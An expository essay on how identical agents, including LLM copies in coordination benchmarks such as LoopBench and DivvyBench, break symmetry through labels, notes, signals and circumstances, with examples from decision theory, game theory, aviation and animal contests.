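Before each choice, an agent saw its own and its neighbours' past colours, and private notes it had written in the previous round. The experimenters ran each setting five times for 15 rounds, at temperature 1. The first number in each cell below measures how close the agents stayed to the best possible result, where 0 means no improvement on the start and 100 means the best result throughout. The second is the percentage of steps in which the number of matching neighbours did not rise.

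| Size of ring | O3 | GPT-4.1 Nano | Random choice | Programmed rule, updating 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 72.5 / 98.7 | 1.2 / 98.7 | 68.8 / 86.7 | 75.0 / 89.3 |
| 5 agents | 57.5 / 100 | 4.4 / 92.0 | 54.4 / 85.3 | 80.0 / 93.3 |
| 11 agents | 69.9 / 99.0 | 2.5 / 89.0 | 50.0 / 66.7 | 83.2 / 93.0 |

OpenAI's reasoning model O3 did far better than the small GPT-4.1 Nano, but on the two smaller rings it stayed only slightly closer to the best result than random choice did. Those rings are easy to colour well by luck. In a ring of three, any colouring that uses both colours is the best possible, and separate coin tosses produce one 75% of the time. O3's clearer advantage was that it stopped changing once it had a good colouring. The second score means little by itself, though. GPT-4.1 Nano also scored 98.7 on the ring of three, because agents that all keep flipping together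 never make the colouring worse.

O3's notes show how it got out of the loop. Its agents began with greedy rules, then noticed the oscillation and added notes such as "wait one turn before switching". If all the copies adopt that rule at the same moment, it can't separate them, because they all wait together. In one run on the ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept flipping, and the ring reached its best colouring a round later. The notes help preserve such a difference because an agent that happens to write "wait" reads it again in the next round. A single random draw can therefore become a lasting role, much as a lucky split does for Crawford and Haller's players.

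Smaller models may be able to follow such notes without being able to invent them. O3-mini had consistently failed on the ring of three, but when the experimenters gave it the notes from a successful O3 run, it broke out of the loop in two of three trials.

*LoopBench* cannot show how much of O3's success came from history, because every prompt also contained the agent's own number and its neighbours' numbers. Even without remembering anything, an agent could use these numbers to decide who should wait. In a smaller test on the ring of three, GPT-5.1 proposed such a rule, in which the agent with the smallest number would switch and the others would stay when all of them kept choosing the same colour.

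## Labels that tell the agents apart

GPT-5.1 used player labels when it proposed that the agent with the smallest number on the ring should switch. This rule doesn't depend on chance or a record of earlier rounds, but the agents must have different numbers that their neighbours can see, and they must all turn those numbers into roles in the same way.

A single bit can be enough for two exact copies to take different roles, because they already share whatever rule *f* contains. Strangers wearing badges numbered 1 and 2 would still have to agree on which number goes first. If one robot's input contains a 0 and the other's a 1, and *f* maps 0 to "proceed" and 1 to "yield", the robots get through the corridor every time. In the crossing game they then average 1.5 each, compared with at most 0.32 when they share one random strategy and have a single try.

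### How many labels a group needs

If *n* deterministic copies must all act differently, they need *n* distinct labels, since two copies with the same label and otherwise identical inputs do the same thing. In binary, the labels take 1 bit for two agents, 4 bits for ten and 7 bits for a hundred.

Groups need fewer labels when several agents can share a role. A group choosing a leader needs only two, "leader" for one agent and "follower" for all the others. Two labels are also enough for the hundred agents in a case from *Theory of Scene*, who harvest from a common pool that can regrow 50 units per round and must each take a whole number of units. The pool lasts if 50 agents take one unit each and the other 50 take nothing, so each agent only needs to know which half it is in.

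Copies also need to know which labels are in use. If the labels are always 1 and 2, each robot can look up its role in a fixed table. But if any two robots from a fleet of a hundred might meet, every fixed table that assigns two roles to the hundred serial numbers will give many pairs of robots the same role. The robots can still use a rule such as "the lower number goes first", but each then has to know the other's number.

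### Wei Dai's numbered copies

Agents can have distinct labels and a shared procedure that uses those labels poorly. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (Wei Dai, 2010) shows this with a puzzle about an agent that has just learned it is one of two copies, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

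Dai was working on updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have judged best before learning which situation it is in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out two versions of the theory. In the original version, UDT1, an agent takes its input as given and compares the possible outputs. For the copy with number 1:

value of letter *Y* = sum over outcomes *E* of *M*(1, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

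Here *U*(*E*) is the payoff in outcome *E*, and *M*(1, *Y*, *E*) is the probability of that outcome if the procedure returns *Y* when its input is 1. The difficulty is what copy 1 should expect copy 2 to do:

| Copy 1's expectation about copy 2 | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| It will choose the same letter as copy 1 | $0 | $0 |
| It is equally likely to choose either letter | $5 | $5 |
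| It will choose B | $10 | $0 |
| It will choose A | $0 | $10 |

Under either of the first two expectations, A and B tie, and if both copies break the tie alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. The copies succeed if copy 1 expects B and copy 2 expects A, or the reverse, but UDT1 does not determine which pair of expectations to adopt. A designer could build in one pair, but then the designer, rather than UDT1, would be assigning the roles.

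Dai had assumed that the best overall plan would emerge if an agent chose each output well, according to an explanation that *UDT1.01* reproduces. The puzzle was an apparent counterexample, and Dai's solution, UDT1.1, has the agent choose the whole plan directly. Before using its number, each copy compares complete maps from numbers to letters:

| Letter for copy 1 | Letter for copy 2 | Payoff to each |
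|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie for best, so the copies still have to break a tie. But they now need to choose the same map, which makes this a matching game, and deterministic copies can win it with any shared rule, such as taking whichever of the two maps comes first alphabetically. Each copy then looks up its own number in that map to find its letter. If each copy flipped its own coin instead, they would choose different maps half the time. Copy 1 would then take its letter from one map and copy 2 from the other, and both would get the same letter.

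*Functional Side Effects*, a post about Dai's puzzle, objects that a copy using UDT1.1 acts as though it controlled both copies' outputs. That is reasonable when both copies want the same thing, but the number could also change what a copy wants. In a variant discussed below the post, copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they differ. A participant defends UDT1.1 by imagining that each copy stores its number unread, picks a map, and then reads the number. If reading the number would change the copy's preferences, the copy has even more reason to pick the map first.

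Whether the copies will still follow a map after reading their numbers depends on the payoffs. In Dai's puzzle and the crossing game, neither agent can gain by departing from a successful map. A robot assigned to yield in the crossing game would prefer the other role, but if it proceeds anyway it gets −4 instead of 1. In the variant with deaths, one copy dies under every map, and that copy could save itself by changing its letter. Labels can assign roles there, but the copy assigned to die will accept its role only if it is committed to following the earlier plan.

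Choosing whole maps can also take a lot of computation. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that acts repeatedly and needs a plan for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations and two actions per step, five steps allow about 2.1 billion plans, and ten steps allow 2¹⁰²³. Numbered copies can usually avoid such a large search. Ten copies choosing among ten letters have ten billion possible maps, about 3.6 million of which give every copy a different letter, but a procedure can go straight to "copy *k* takes the *k*th letter" without comparing the maps.

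### DivvyBench

*Theory of Scene* tests how well language models turn labels into roles. Its benchmark, DivvyBench, gives two agents ten steps to take eight targets. At each step, both agents choose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. They take a light target only if exactly one of them chooses it, and a heavy target only if both do. Depending on the setting, the targets are all light, all heavy, or four of each.

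The targets are coloured balls on a table, areas for drones to survey or places in a home to search. In each setting, each method played 50 episodes with each kind of target, for a total of 150. An episode counted as a success only if the agents took every target in time. A pair that plays perfectly needs four steps in the light setting, eight in the heavy one and six in the mixed one.

In the main experiment, both agents ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at temperature 0.7 with thinking mode off. They saw the targets in the same order and could see each other's past choices. One agent's prompt labeled it the leader, and the other's labeled it the follower. Both prompts added that this label was the only difference between the agents.

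The paper's method, also called Theory of Scene, adds instructions to the prompt that ask each agent to work out whether the roles already divide the work, and then what each target requires. Both agents take the first target that needs two agents, using an order each can work out from the scene, and they divide the targets that need only one agent by role. In an episode with both heavy and light balls, both agents began with the red ball, the first heavy one on the list. Once only light balls remained, the leader took orange and the follower took purple.

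These instructions already give the agents most of the shared rule, which is to divide the targets by role. The agents still have to work out which targets to divide, which order to use and which share belongs to the leader. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model can apply a general rule to a particular scene than of whether copies would invent the rule themselves.

With the instructions held fixed, the experimenters varied the labels. These are the success rates at temperature 0:

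| Label | Light targets | Heavy targets | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Index (A0 and A1) | 92.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Leader and follower | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without labels, the agents could meet at heavy targets every time but almost never finished dividing the light ones. Exact copies with equal inputs would never have taken a light target, yet these agents took one in about a fifth of the steps. They must have differed slightly even at temperature 0, perhaps because of small variations in the hardware's calculations.

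Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 barely changed the success rate of agents without labels, which was 12.7% and 11.3% respectively with light targets. Agents with an index succeeded 99.3% of the time at both temperatures.

Names and indices carry the same one bit of information, so the advantage of "leader" and "follower" at temperature 0 must come from how the model uses the words. "Leader" may suggest more readily than an index which agent takes the first item. But the printed prompt for the leader and follower also includes the indices A0 and A1, so those agents may have had both kinds of label. The targets in each of the three scenarios were the same in every episode, so at temperature 0 the 150 episodes were close to repeats of three cases. This makes the gap between 92.7% and 100% weaker evidence than 150 independent tests would give.

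Agents can do well within the ten-step limit without labels if they randomize properly. Two copies that each picked uniformly at random from the remaining targets would clear the light setting within the limit about 98% of the time. If they also always met at the first heavy target on the list, they would complete about 95% of the mixed episodes. The low scores without labels are therefore largely due to how poorly language models randomize.

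Labels should help more with speed, and their wording made a large difference to it. Uniform random choice would waste about 24% of the steps in an average light episode. At temperature 0, agents labeled with an index also wasted about 24%, while agents named "leader" and "follower" wasted 9%.

### Role names without a rule

The experimenters also named the agents leader and follower without giving them the instructions for dividing targets. At temperature 0, these agents completed none of the light episodes with coloured balls, no better than agents with identical prompts. The names told the agents apart but did not determine which balls belonged to each. Both agents reasoned from the same scene, chose the same ball, and revised their choices in the same way after colliding.

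As with the two Waymo cars, *f* mapped different inputs to the same action.

Every method in the main comparison had the leader and follower labels, so they differ only in how the agents reasoned:

| Method | What each agent does | Light | Heavy | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Takes the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Focal | Takes the option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
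| CFD | Rejects choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Classic ToM | Predicts the partner and responds | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| ProAgent | Infers the partner's intention | 68.7% | 72.0% | 34.7% |
| HypMinds | Tests hypotheses about the partner | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% |
| Theory of Scene | Divides the scene by role | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

With light targets, all six alternatives did worse than uniform random choice would have done. CFD, a check that Hayler and colleagues devised, is at a particular disadvantage because it rejects conventions that could just as well be reversed. The agents need such a convention, since any rule that sends the leader to one ball and the follower to another is reversible.

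Success depended on the part of the Theory of Scene instructions about what each target requires, which includes the rule for dividing light targets. Without that part, success fell to 83.3% with light targets, 76.0% with heavy ones and 18.0% in the mixed setting. Without the part about whether the roles already divide the work, success stayed at 97.3% or above. The agents kept their labels in both tests.

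The advantage also held on three other models, where agents with the full instructions averaged 98% to 100% success across the settings. ReAct's success with light targets ranged from 45% on Qwen3.5-9B to 93% on GPT-OSS-20B, so agents without a rule separate much more readily on some models than on others.

### Predicting the partner in practice

In three of the methods in the table, each agent predicts its partner's choice, an ability psychologists call theory of mind (ToM). The predictions were usually right when the agents had to meet and usually wrong when they had to separate. With heavy targets, Classic ToM was right about 92% of the time. With light targets, it was right 34% of the time at the first step and 31% afterwards, so seeing the partner's past choices did not help. The other two methods were also right about 30% of the time with light targets after the first step.

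Exact copies cannot predict each other's choices correctly and then respond by choosing differently. With light targets, a prediction can therefore be correct only if labels or random draws have already led the agents to reason differently.

Agents that predicted their partners nevertheless did better than ReAct with light targets. A wrong prediction does no harm if the two agents end up at different targets, and predicting probably gave their sampled reasoning more chances to diverge. The same divergence hurt performance with heavy targets, where all three methods did worse than ReAct.

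Adding the Theory of Scene instructions to Classic ToM raised its success rate from 72.7% to 88.7% with light targets, but lowered it from 86.7% to 68.7% with heavy ones. The agents now had the common rule, but they still based their choices on their predictions, which could differ.

Prediction caused a different problem in GovSim, the game with the common pool. Five agents harvested from the pool for up to 12 rounds, and it collapsed if too little remained. Agents that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take a lot first. The pool lasted an average of 32% of the available rounds with Classic ToM and 85% with Theory of Scene. The agents didn't need different roles here, since each could safely take 10 units from a full pool of 100.

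Predicting everyone also becomes impractical in large groups. With a hundred agents, HypMinds tried to predict 92 of the other 99, and it lost 48% of its decisions because the answers were too long or unreadable. With a rule based on labels, an agent can find its own share without predicting the others.

### Lists in different orders

Agents can separate without using their labels if they see the same scene differently. In another experiment, researchers reversed the list of targets for one agent and told both agents that their orders might differ. They also tried a shuffled list in which every target had a new position.

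| | Same list | One list reversed | One list shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, light targets | 40.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| ReAct, heavy targets | 96.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Theory of Scene, light targets | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Theory of Scene, heavy targets | 100% | 93.3% | 92.0% |

ReAct agents tended to take the first item on their list. When one agent's list was reversed, they started at opposite ends and rarely collided, but the same habit kept them from ever meeting at a heavy target. List order had become an accidental label, and the agents acted on it whether or not the task called for different choices.

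The agents have to ignore this difference to meet. Under Theory of Scene, when both agents had the same list, they followed its order in 94% of their decisions. When one list was reversed, they sorted the targets by name in 62% of their decisions, which gives both agents the same order whatever their lists. Most of the remaining disagreements came at the first step, and the agents could usually recover because both saw that nothing had been taken.

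A difference between copies is therefore most useful when they can choose whether to act on it. In the mixed setting, where they must act on it at some points in an episode and ignore it at others, reversing one list lowered ReAct's score from 56.7% to 5.3% and Theory of Scene's from 99.3% to 83.3%.

### Agent indices in shared networks

Labels serve the same purpose in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents controlled by neural networks learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive. Designers commonly train a single network for the whole team, so that every agent's experience improves the same policy. To let the agents behave differently, designers add an index to each agent's observation, often as a row of zeros with a 1 in that agent's position.

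The XOR game shows what the index changes. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the network chooses A when it receives index 1, and *p*₂ the same for index 2:

chance of success = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)

An index lets the network learn to choose A for one agent and B for the other, and so succeed every time. Without one, *p*₁ and *p*₂ must be equal, and the chance of success is at most 1/2. An index also solves the problem in the game that Kuba and colleagues describe, where half the team must choose 0 and the other half 1, because the shared policy can then choose a different action for each half.

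The network still has to learn to use the index. If both probabilities are exactly 1/2, the gradient is zero, but once they differ, training pushes them further apart, as with the unstable equilibrium that Emmons and colleagues describe. Random starting weights and chance events during training normally make them differ. Which agent gets which role is therefore a matter of chance, but both agents follow the same assignment because they use the same network.

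With an index, the network can also learn real differences between agents, such as one robot being slower than its teammates. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives a test for such differences. Two agents have the same structural type if swapping them, and renaming states, actions and observations to match, changes the performance of any team policy only by swapping the two agents' results. When all the agents have the same type, an index carries no information about their abilities or their task and only serves to tell them apart.

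Wang and Lawry also distinguish an agent's type from its behaviour. The two players in the XOR game have the same type, even if a trained network always sends one to A and the other to B. Teammates can have different types even though they all receive the same reward.

### How aircraft settle a tie

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which can tell the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft have the system, one should climb while the other descends. Two identical systems could give the same instruction, so both aircraft would climb or both would descend.

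Usually one system detects the threat slightly earlier. It chooses a direction and transmits it, and the other system takes the opposite direction. Sometimes both choose at almost the same moment and pick the same direction. Every aircraft has a 24-bit address in its transponder, the radio device that identifies it, and each system has both addresses. In that case, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its direction, and the other keeps its original choice.

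An aircraft's address is a good tie-breaker because it doesn't depend on how the aircraft is flying. Two aircraft may have the same speed, height and view of each other, but they should never have the same address. A 24-bit address allows about 16.8 million different values. The rule also works for any pair, because each system compares the two addresses instead of looking up its own in a fixed table.

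### When labels fail

Labels fail most simply when two agents have the same one. If two aircraft had the same address, neither would have the higher one, so the rule would not make either reverse. Copying makes duplicates particularly likely among software agents. If an agent remembers "I am unit 1", its copy will remember the same thing, so a designer has to assign the labels after the copying, as in Dai's puzzle, or store them somewhere that is not copied.

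Private labels can fail even when they are all different. Suppose each robot in a fleet of a hundred knows its own number but not its partner's, and robots numbered 1 to 50 take A while the rest take B. Two robots that meet at random succeed in the XOR game 50.5% of the time, hardly better than by tossing coins. A pair that fails once will fail at every later meeting, whereas a pair that tosses coins has a new chance each time.

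If the two robots can try repeatedly, they can make better use of private numbers by writing them in binary. In the first round, each robot takes A if its first digit is 0 and B if it is 1. In the second round they use the second digit, and so on. Two different numbers differ in at least one digit, so any two robots from the fleet are certain to succeed within seven rounds, which coin flips can't guarantee.

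Agents with clear public labels can still disagree about which rule to apply to them. If one company's robots let the lower number go first and another's let the higher number go first, two robots from different companies will both proceed or both yield when they meet. In DivvyBench, agents running different models largely avoided this problem. With the Theory of Scene instructions, Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in every episode alongside Gemma-4-26B and in 98% alongside the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. However, those agents had the same written instructions and several chances to recover from a collision, and two robots in a corridor may not have these advantages.

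Finally, a label can assign roles reliably but unfairly. If the robot with the lower number always goes first in the crossing game, it ends up with 200 after a hundred meetings and the other robot with 100. They could get 150 each by alternating, if both keep the same count of their meetings. A single owner who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either arrangement. If the robots have separate owners, each owner benefits from having the lower number and may be tempted to claim one falsely.

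A fleet can share the better role more evenly without keeping any count. Suppose ten robots, numbered 1 to 10, all meet each other equally often. Under "lower number first", robot 1 always goes first and robot 10 never does. Another rule is that the lower number goes first when the two numbers have an odd sum, and the higher number goes first when the sum is even. Each robot then has priority over four or five of the other nine. The order within each pair is still fixed, so this rule does not help two robots that only meet each other.

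Even a rule that shares the roles evenly ignores circumstances. The robot with priority may be empty while the other carries an urgent delivery, and a taxi with index 1 may always take the trip to work even when the other taxi is closer. A trained network can learn exceptions if its observations include the relevant facts, but a rule based only on the numbers will send the wrong robot first whenever that robot's number gives it priority.

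## Signals and circumstances outside the agents

Robots without ID numbers can still take different roles if their situations differ when they meet. One may have reached a corridor first, have the other on its right, or face a green light while the other faces a red one. These differences last only as long as the encounter, so a robot that goes first in one encounter can go second in the next.

### A traffic light for the crossing game

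Suppose a light at the corridor shows green at one end and red at the other, and a fair coin decides which end gets green. Both robots follow the rule "proceed on green, yield on red". Each gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5. Without the light, each gets an average of about 0.29 at the equilibrium mix.

Neither robot gains by disobeying if it expects the other to obey:

| The robot sees | The other robot | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
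|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Yields | 2 | 0 |
| Red | Proceeds | 1 | −4 |

Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974. A device picks a combination of actions at random, from probabilities that all the players know, and recommends to each player only that player's own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if every player does best by following every recommendation, provided that the others follow theirs. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, derive the conditions for a game of Chicken, and the same steps work for the crossing game. Let PY be the probability that the device recommends "proceed" to the first robot and "yield" to the second, and define PP, YP and YY in the same way. The first robot should obey "proceed" if:

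2PY − 4PP ≥ PP, or 2PY ≥ 5PP

It should obey "yield" if:

YP ≥ 2YY − 4YP, or 5YP ≥ 2YY

The second robot's conditions are the same with PY and YP swapped. The fair light meets all four conditions, because PY and YP are both 1/2 and the other two probabilities are 0. No device can give both robots more than 1.5, since their payoffs add up to 3 when they take different roles and to less when they don't.

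These conditions also determine how much a light can malfunction before the robots should stop obeying it. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes defective traffic lights, where a driver who sees green can't be certain that the crossing traffic sees red. If the only fault is that both ends sometimes show green, a robot should still obey green as long as this happens at most one time in six. If the only fault is that both ends sometimes show red, it should still obey red as long as this happens at most five times in nine.

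Robots that know about the first fault, in which both see green 10% of the time, can do better by proceeding on red and waiting on green. Each robot then earns 1.35 on average, compared with 0.95 for proceeding on green, because both now wait when the light fails. Which colour means "go" is a convention. *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) likewise includes the social norm about the colours in its account of why drivers obey the light.

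The equilibrium test involves one player changing its action alone. Copies often can't do this, but these robots can as long as the light works, because only one of them sees green at each meeting. A change in how *f* responds to green therefore changes only that robot's action.

### What a shared signal has to point to

If a coin that both robots watch replaces the light, they still act alike, because when it lands heads, both receive the input "heads". The rule "on heads, the first robot proceeds" doesn't help, because nothing determines which robot is the first.

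The rule "on heads, the robot at the north end proceeds" works if each robot knows which end it is at. But then the robots' positions distinguish them, and always sending the northern robot first would work without the coin. The coin only makes the arrangement fair to a robot that always starts from the south.

Descriptions of correlated equilibrium can hide the step of telling the agents apart. Duffy and Feltovich mention two players who agree that one will hold firm after heads and the other after tails, but those players already know which of them is which. A traffic light makes this distinction through its wiring, which gives each road separate lamps and so turns one random draw into two different inputs.

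Agents that must make the same choice can use a signal that looks the same to all of them. For example, a lamp above one of three unmarked doors lets two players meet there at once, even though they share no names for the doors. To give two robots different roles, the lamp has to be in a different position relative to each of them, such as above where one of them is standing.

### People who receive recommendations

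Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow such devices, using this version of Chicken:

| | Hold firm | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Yield | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

The two players get 14 in total if both yield and 12 if only one does. A device that sometimes recommends that both yield can therefore beat a fair coin, which it can't do in the crossing game. One of Aumann's devices picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: only the first player holds firm, only the second does, or both yield. Each player then averages 6.33, compared with 6 under the fair coin.

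This device works only if the recommendations are private. A player told to yield knows the partner is equally likely to hold firm or yield, so yielding earns 5 on average and holding firm earns 4.5. If the player could see that the partner would also yield, holding firm would earn 9 instead of 7.

The 192 participants, mostly students, played 40 rounds with changing partners. In 20 of the rounds, each saw a private recommendation. The experimenters announced the probabilities behind the recommendations and made clear that following them was optional. Each participant's recommendations came from one of four devices. "Chance" in the table is how often the recommendations would have matched people's choices if everyone had ignored them and played the random equilibrium.

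| Device | Payoff if both obey | Followed | Chance | Players chose differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holds firm, one yields | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 56.5% |
| The same, but both yield a third of the time | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 57.9% |
| The same, but both hold firm a fifth of the time | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 48.1% |
| The same, but both yield four fifths of the time | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 46.9% |

Without recommendations, the players chose differently in 49.7% of rounds. The first device, the fair traffic light, would have raised that figure to 100% if both players had always obeyed, but it raised it by only about seven points. Both players obeyed in 45% of rounds, and in another 11% both disobeyed and ended up in each other's roles. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between the four devices.

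Obeying the first device had a higher expected payoff than disobeying it, even though partners did not always obey. Participants followed "hold firm" 57% of the time and "yield" 78% of the time. Against partners who obeyed at these rates, a player advised to hold firm could expect about 7.0 from obeying and 6.1 from disobeying. A player advised to yield could expect about 4.7 from obeying and 3.9 from disobeying.

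The last device is not a correlated equilibrium, so people had good reason to ignore it. If everyone else obeyed it, a player told to yield would face a yielding partner eight times in nine, and could earn 8 on average by holding firm, compared with about 6.6 by yielding. By the last five rounds, participants followed its recommendations only about half the time. The third device is a correlated equilibrium, but it gives each player less than the 5.4 they would get from the random equilibrium. Participants followed it only a little more often than chance. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only when these form a correlated equilibrium and improve on the equilibria available without them.

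Doubt that the partner will obey seems to explain much of the disobedience. In a similar experiment, Cason and Sharma (*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*) found that participants were reluctant to follow some recommendations but did follow them when playing against robots that always obeyed. They did so even when other people received the robots' earnings, so concern about how the payoffs were divided probably wasn't the main obstacle. Deterministic copies have no reason for this doubt, because the same function determines what one does on green and what the other does on red.

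Anufriev and colleagues gave people the opposite task, designing a device for rational robot players. In two Chicken games, 93% and 96% of participants found a device the robots would obey, but only 18% and 30% found the best fair one. In the battle of the sexes, where the best device only has to toss a coin between the two good outcomes, 79% found it. The crossing game is more like the battle of the sexes in this respect, so its best device should be easy to find.

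### Contests settled by who came first

Agents can use order of arrival to choose roles when there is no signal such as a light. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) studied how animals might use it to settle a contest over a resource such as territory. Each animal can escalate, fighting until one side is injured or retreats, or display, retreating if the other escalates. Suppose winning is worth 2 and injury is worth −4. If both animals escalate, each gets −1 on average. If both display, each gets 1 on average. If only one escalates, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

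Maynard Smith and Parker looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare mutants can't invade once the whole population uses it. If nothing distinguishes the two animals, the stable strategy here is to escalate half the time, which earns 0.5 on average.

Now suppose that one animal (the owner) arrived before the other (the intruder), that both know it, and that arriving first affects neither strength nor the value of winning. Maynard Smith and Parker call this an uncorrelated asymmetry. If every animal follows the rule "escalate if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder", an animal that is the owner half the time averages 1. A mutant that always escalates gets 2 as owner and −1 as intruder, an average of 0.5. A mutant that always displays also averages 0.5, so the rule is stable. Biologists call the rule Bourgeois, a name Bhaskar also uses for keeping the same roles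 after a split.

The opposite rule, under which the owner leaves and the intruder stays, is just as stable in this model. The population's initial mix of strategies determines which rule evolves.

The random strategy stops being stable once the animals can tell their roles apart. A mutant that follows the ownership rule earns 0.5 against animals that randomize, which is also what those animals earn against each other. But mutants earn 1 against each other, while animals that randomize earn only 0.5 against mutants, so the mutants spread.

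Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, a reprint of a 1980 paper, proves the general result that if two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy can't involve randomizing in either role. The University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* gives a short version of the argument. Suppose owners randomize between escalating and displaying. Both actions must earn the same against intruders, or owners would do better to drop one. So a mutant that always escalates as owner, and otherwise behaves like everyone else, does just as well as they do.

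When animals have no roles, a random strategy can resist such mutants because they do badly against each other. With roles, the mutants avoid this penalty, because a mutant owner only meets intruders, and mutant intruders behave like other intruders. Selection therefore doesn't remove the mutants, and the random strategy fails the test for stability.

The ownership rule and the traffic light are the same kind of solution. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that, in contests where roles have no effect on payoffs, the stable strategies produce exactly the outcome probabilities of the correlated equilibria that treat the players alike and leave a player worse off for disobeying any recommendation. Under the ownership rule, order of arrival supplies the recommendations.

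A rule is stable only if the losers have a reason to accept losing. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, points out that an animal without a territory may have almost no chance of reproducing if ownership always wins and vacancies are rare. It has little to lose even from a fight that is likely to kill it, so it should fight. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. In the crossing game, yielding is far better than colliding, so the robot that yields has no such reason to break the rule.

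### The speckled wood butterfly

Grafen allows that the ownership rule could survive among speckled wood butterflies. Males occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they wait for females. The patches move and vanish within hours, so a male without a patch may soon find one.

The best-known test of the rule used this species. Nick Davies, interviewed about the work in *Revisiting Davies 1978* (Sridhar, 2018), spent the summer of 1976 watching marked males in a wood near Oxford. When an intruder flew into an occupied patch, the two males spiralled upwards together for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies then caught owners in a net, waited for a newcomer to settle, and released the original owner. The newcomer won every time, even after only a minute or two on the patch. To check that the net hadn't weakened the owners, Davies released some onto empty patches, which they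 quickly took back.

In five cases, Davies slipped a second male into a patch without the owner noticing. When the two eventually met, they fought far harder than usual. Each had held the patch, so the rule "owner stays" applied to both. Two robots would collide for the same reason if each had computed that it reached the corridor first.

Later studies found a different pattern. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (1983), Wickman and Wiklund reported 17 cases in which an owner left for a few minutes and then took its patch back from a newcomer. The fights they filmed lasted 50 to 85 seconds on average in the first days and about 10 seconds after a week. Kemp and Wiklund experimented on two populations and concluded in *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004) that ownership is not an arbitrary cue in this species. They also ruled out the sun's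 warmth as the reason owners win. In their account, more aggressive males end up holding the patches, and winning makes them more likely to win again.

Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to accept the arbitrary rule. He now thinks intruders left quickly because patches were plentiful and hardly worth a fight. But a patch can be valuable. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues put males in an enclosure with a single sunny patch, and residents got about twice as many matings as the others (*Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, 2007). Leimar and McNamara write in *Game theory in biology* (2023) that, across species, owners probably tend to win because they are stronger or value the territory more.

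These findings undermine the butterfly example, but not the mathematics. Maynard Smith and Parker had said they could not give an example of a perfectly uncorrelated asymmetry, because any real difference probably has some effect on strength or on the value of winning. Identical robots fit their assumptions better than butterflies do, because neither robot is more aggressive and reaching the corridor first needn't make a robot better at getting through it.

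Robots do need to agree about who came first. Suppose each independently misjudges the order with probability *m*. Both then think they were first with probability *m*(1 − *m*), and both think they were second with the same probability. Under "first to arrive goes first", each robot in the crossing game averages:

1.5 − 7*m*(1 − *m*)

If each robot is wrong about which arrived first one time in ten, the average drops from 1.5 to 0.87. Once the error rate passes about 17%, a robot that believes it was first does better by yielding. Mistakes are most likely when the robots arrive almost together, so they need a different rule for close arrivals.

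### Four cars at a crossroads

In many countries, a driver at a crossroads without lights or signs must yield to a car coming from the right. If one car comes from the south and another from the east, the car from the south has the other on its right and waits. The car from the east has nobody on its right and goes first. Both drivers follow the same rule, but their positions give them different roles.

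The rule also works for three cars. If they come from the south, east and north, only the northern car has no other car on its right. It goes first, then the eastern car, then the southern one.

When cars arrive from all four directions at once, every driver has a car on the right and must wait. South waits for east, east for north, north for west and west for south. Each driver sees the same scene, with one car to the left, one ahead and one to the right. The crossroads is like the ring of four processors acting in lockstep, so no deterministic rule that uses only what each driver sees relative to their own car will help, including one that replaces "right" with "left".

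The rule fails in the opposite way when two robots meet head-on in the narrow corridor. Neither has the other on its right, so both proceed and collide.

Only one of the four drivers needs to be chosen to go first, because the ordinary rule of yielding to the right then settles the order of the rest. If the southern car crosses, the western driver no longer has a car on the right and goes next, followed by the northern and eastern cars. Drivers who share a compass can start this sequence with a rule such as "if all four are waiting, the car from the north goes first". Without a shared compass, they can randomize. If each sets off with probability 1/4, exactly one does so 42% of the time.

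## Exchanging messages and random numbers

Four drivers stuck at a crossroads cannot agree on an order by talking if they are deterministic copies with the same view, because all four send the same message at the same moment. Kuhn notes in *Theory of Distributed Systems* that identical processors on a ring stay in the same state even if they can all tell clockwise from anticlockwise.

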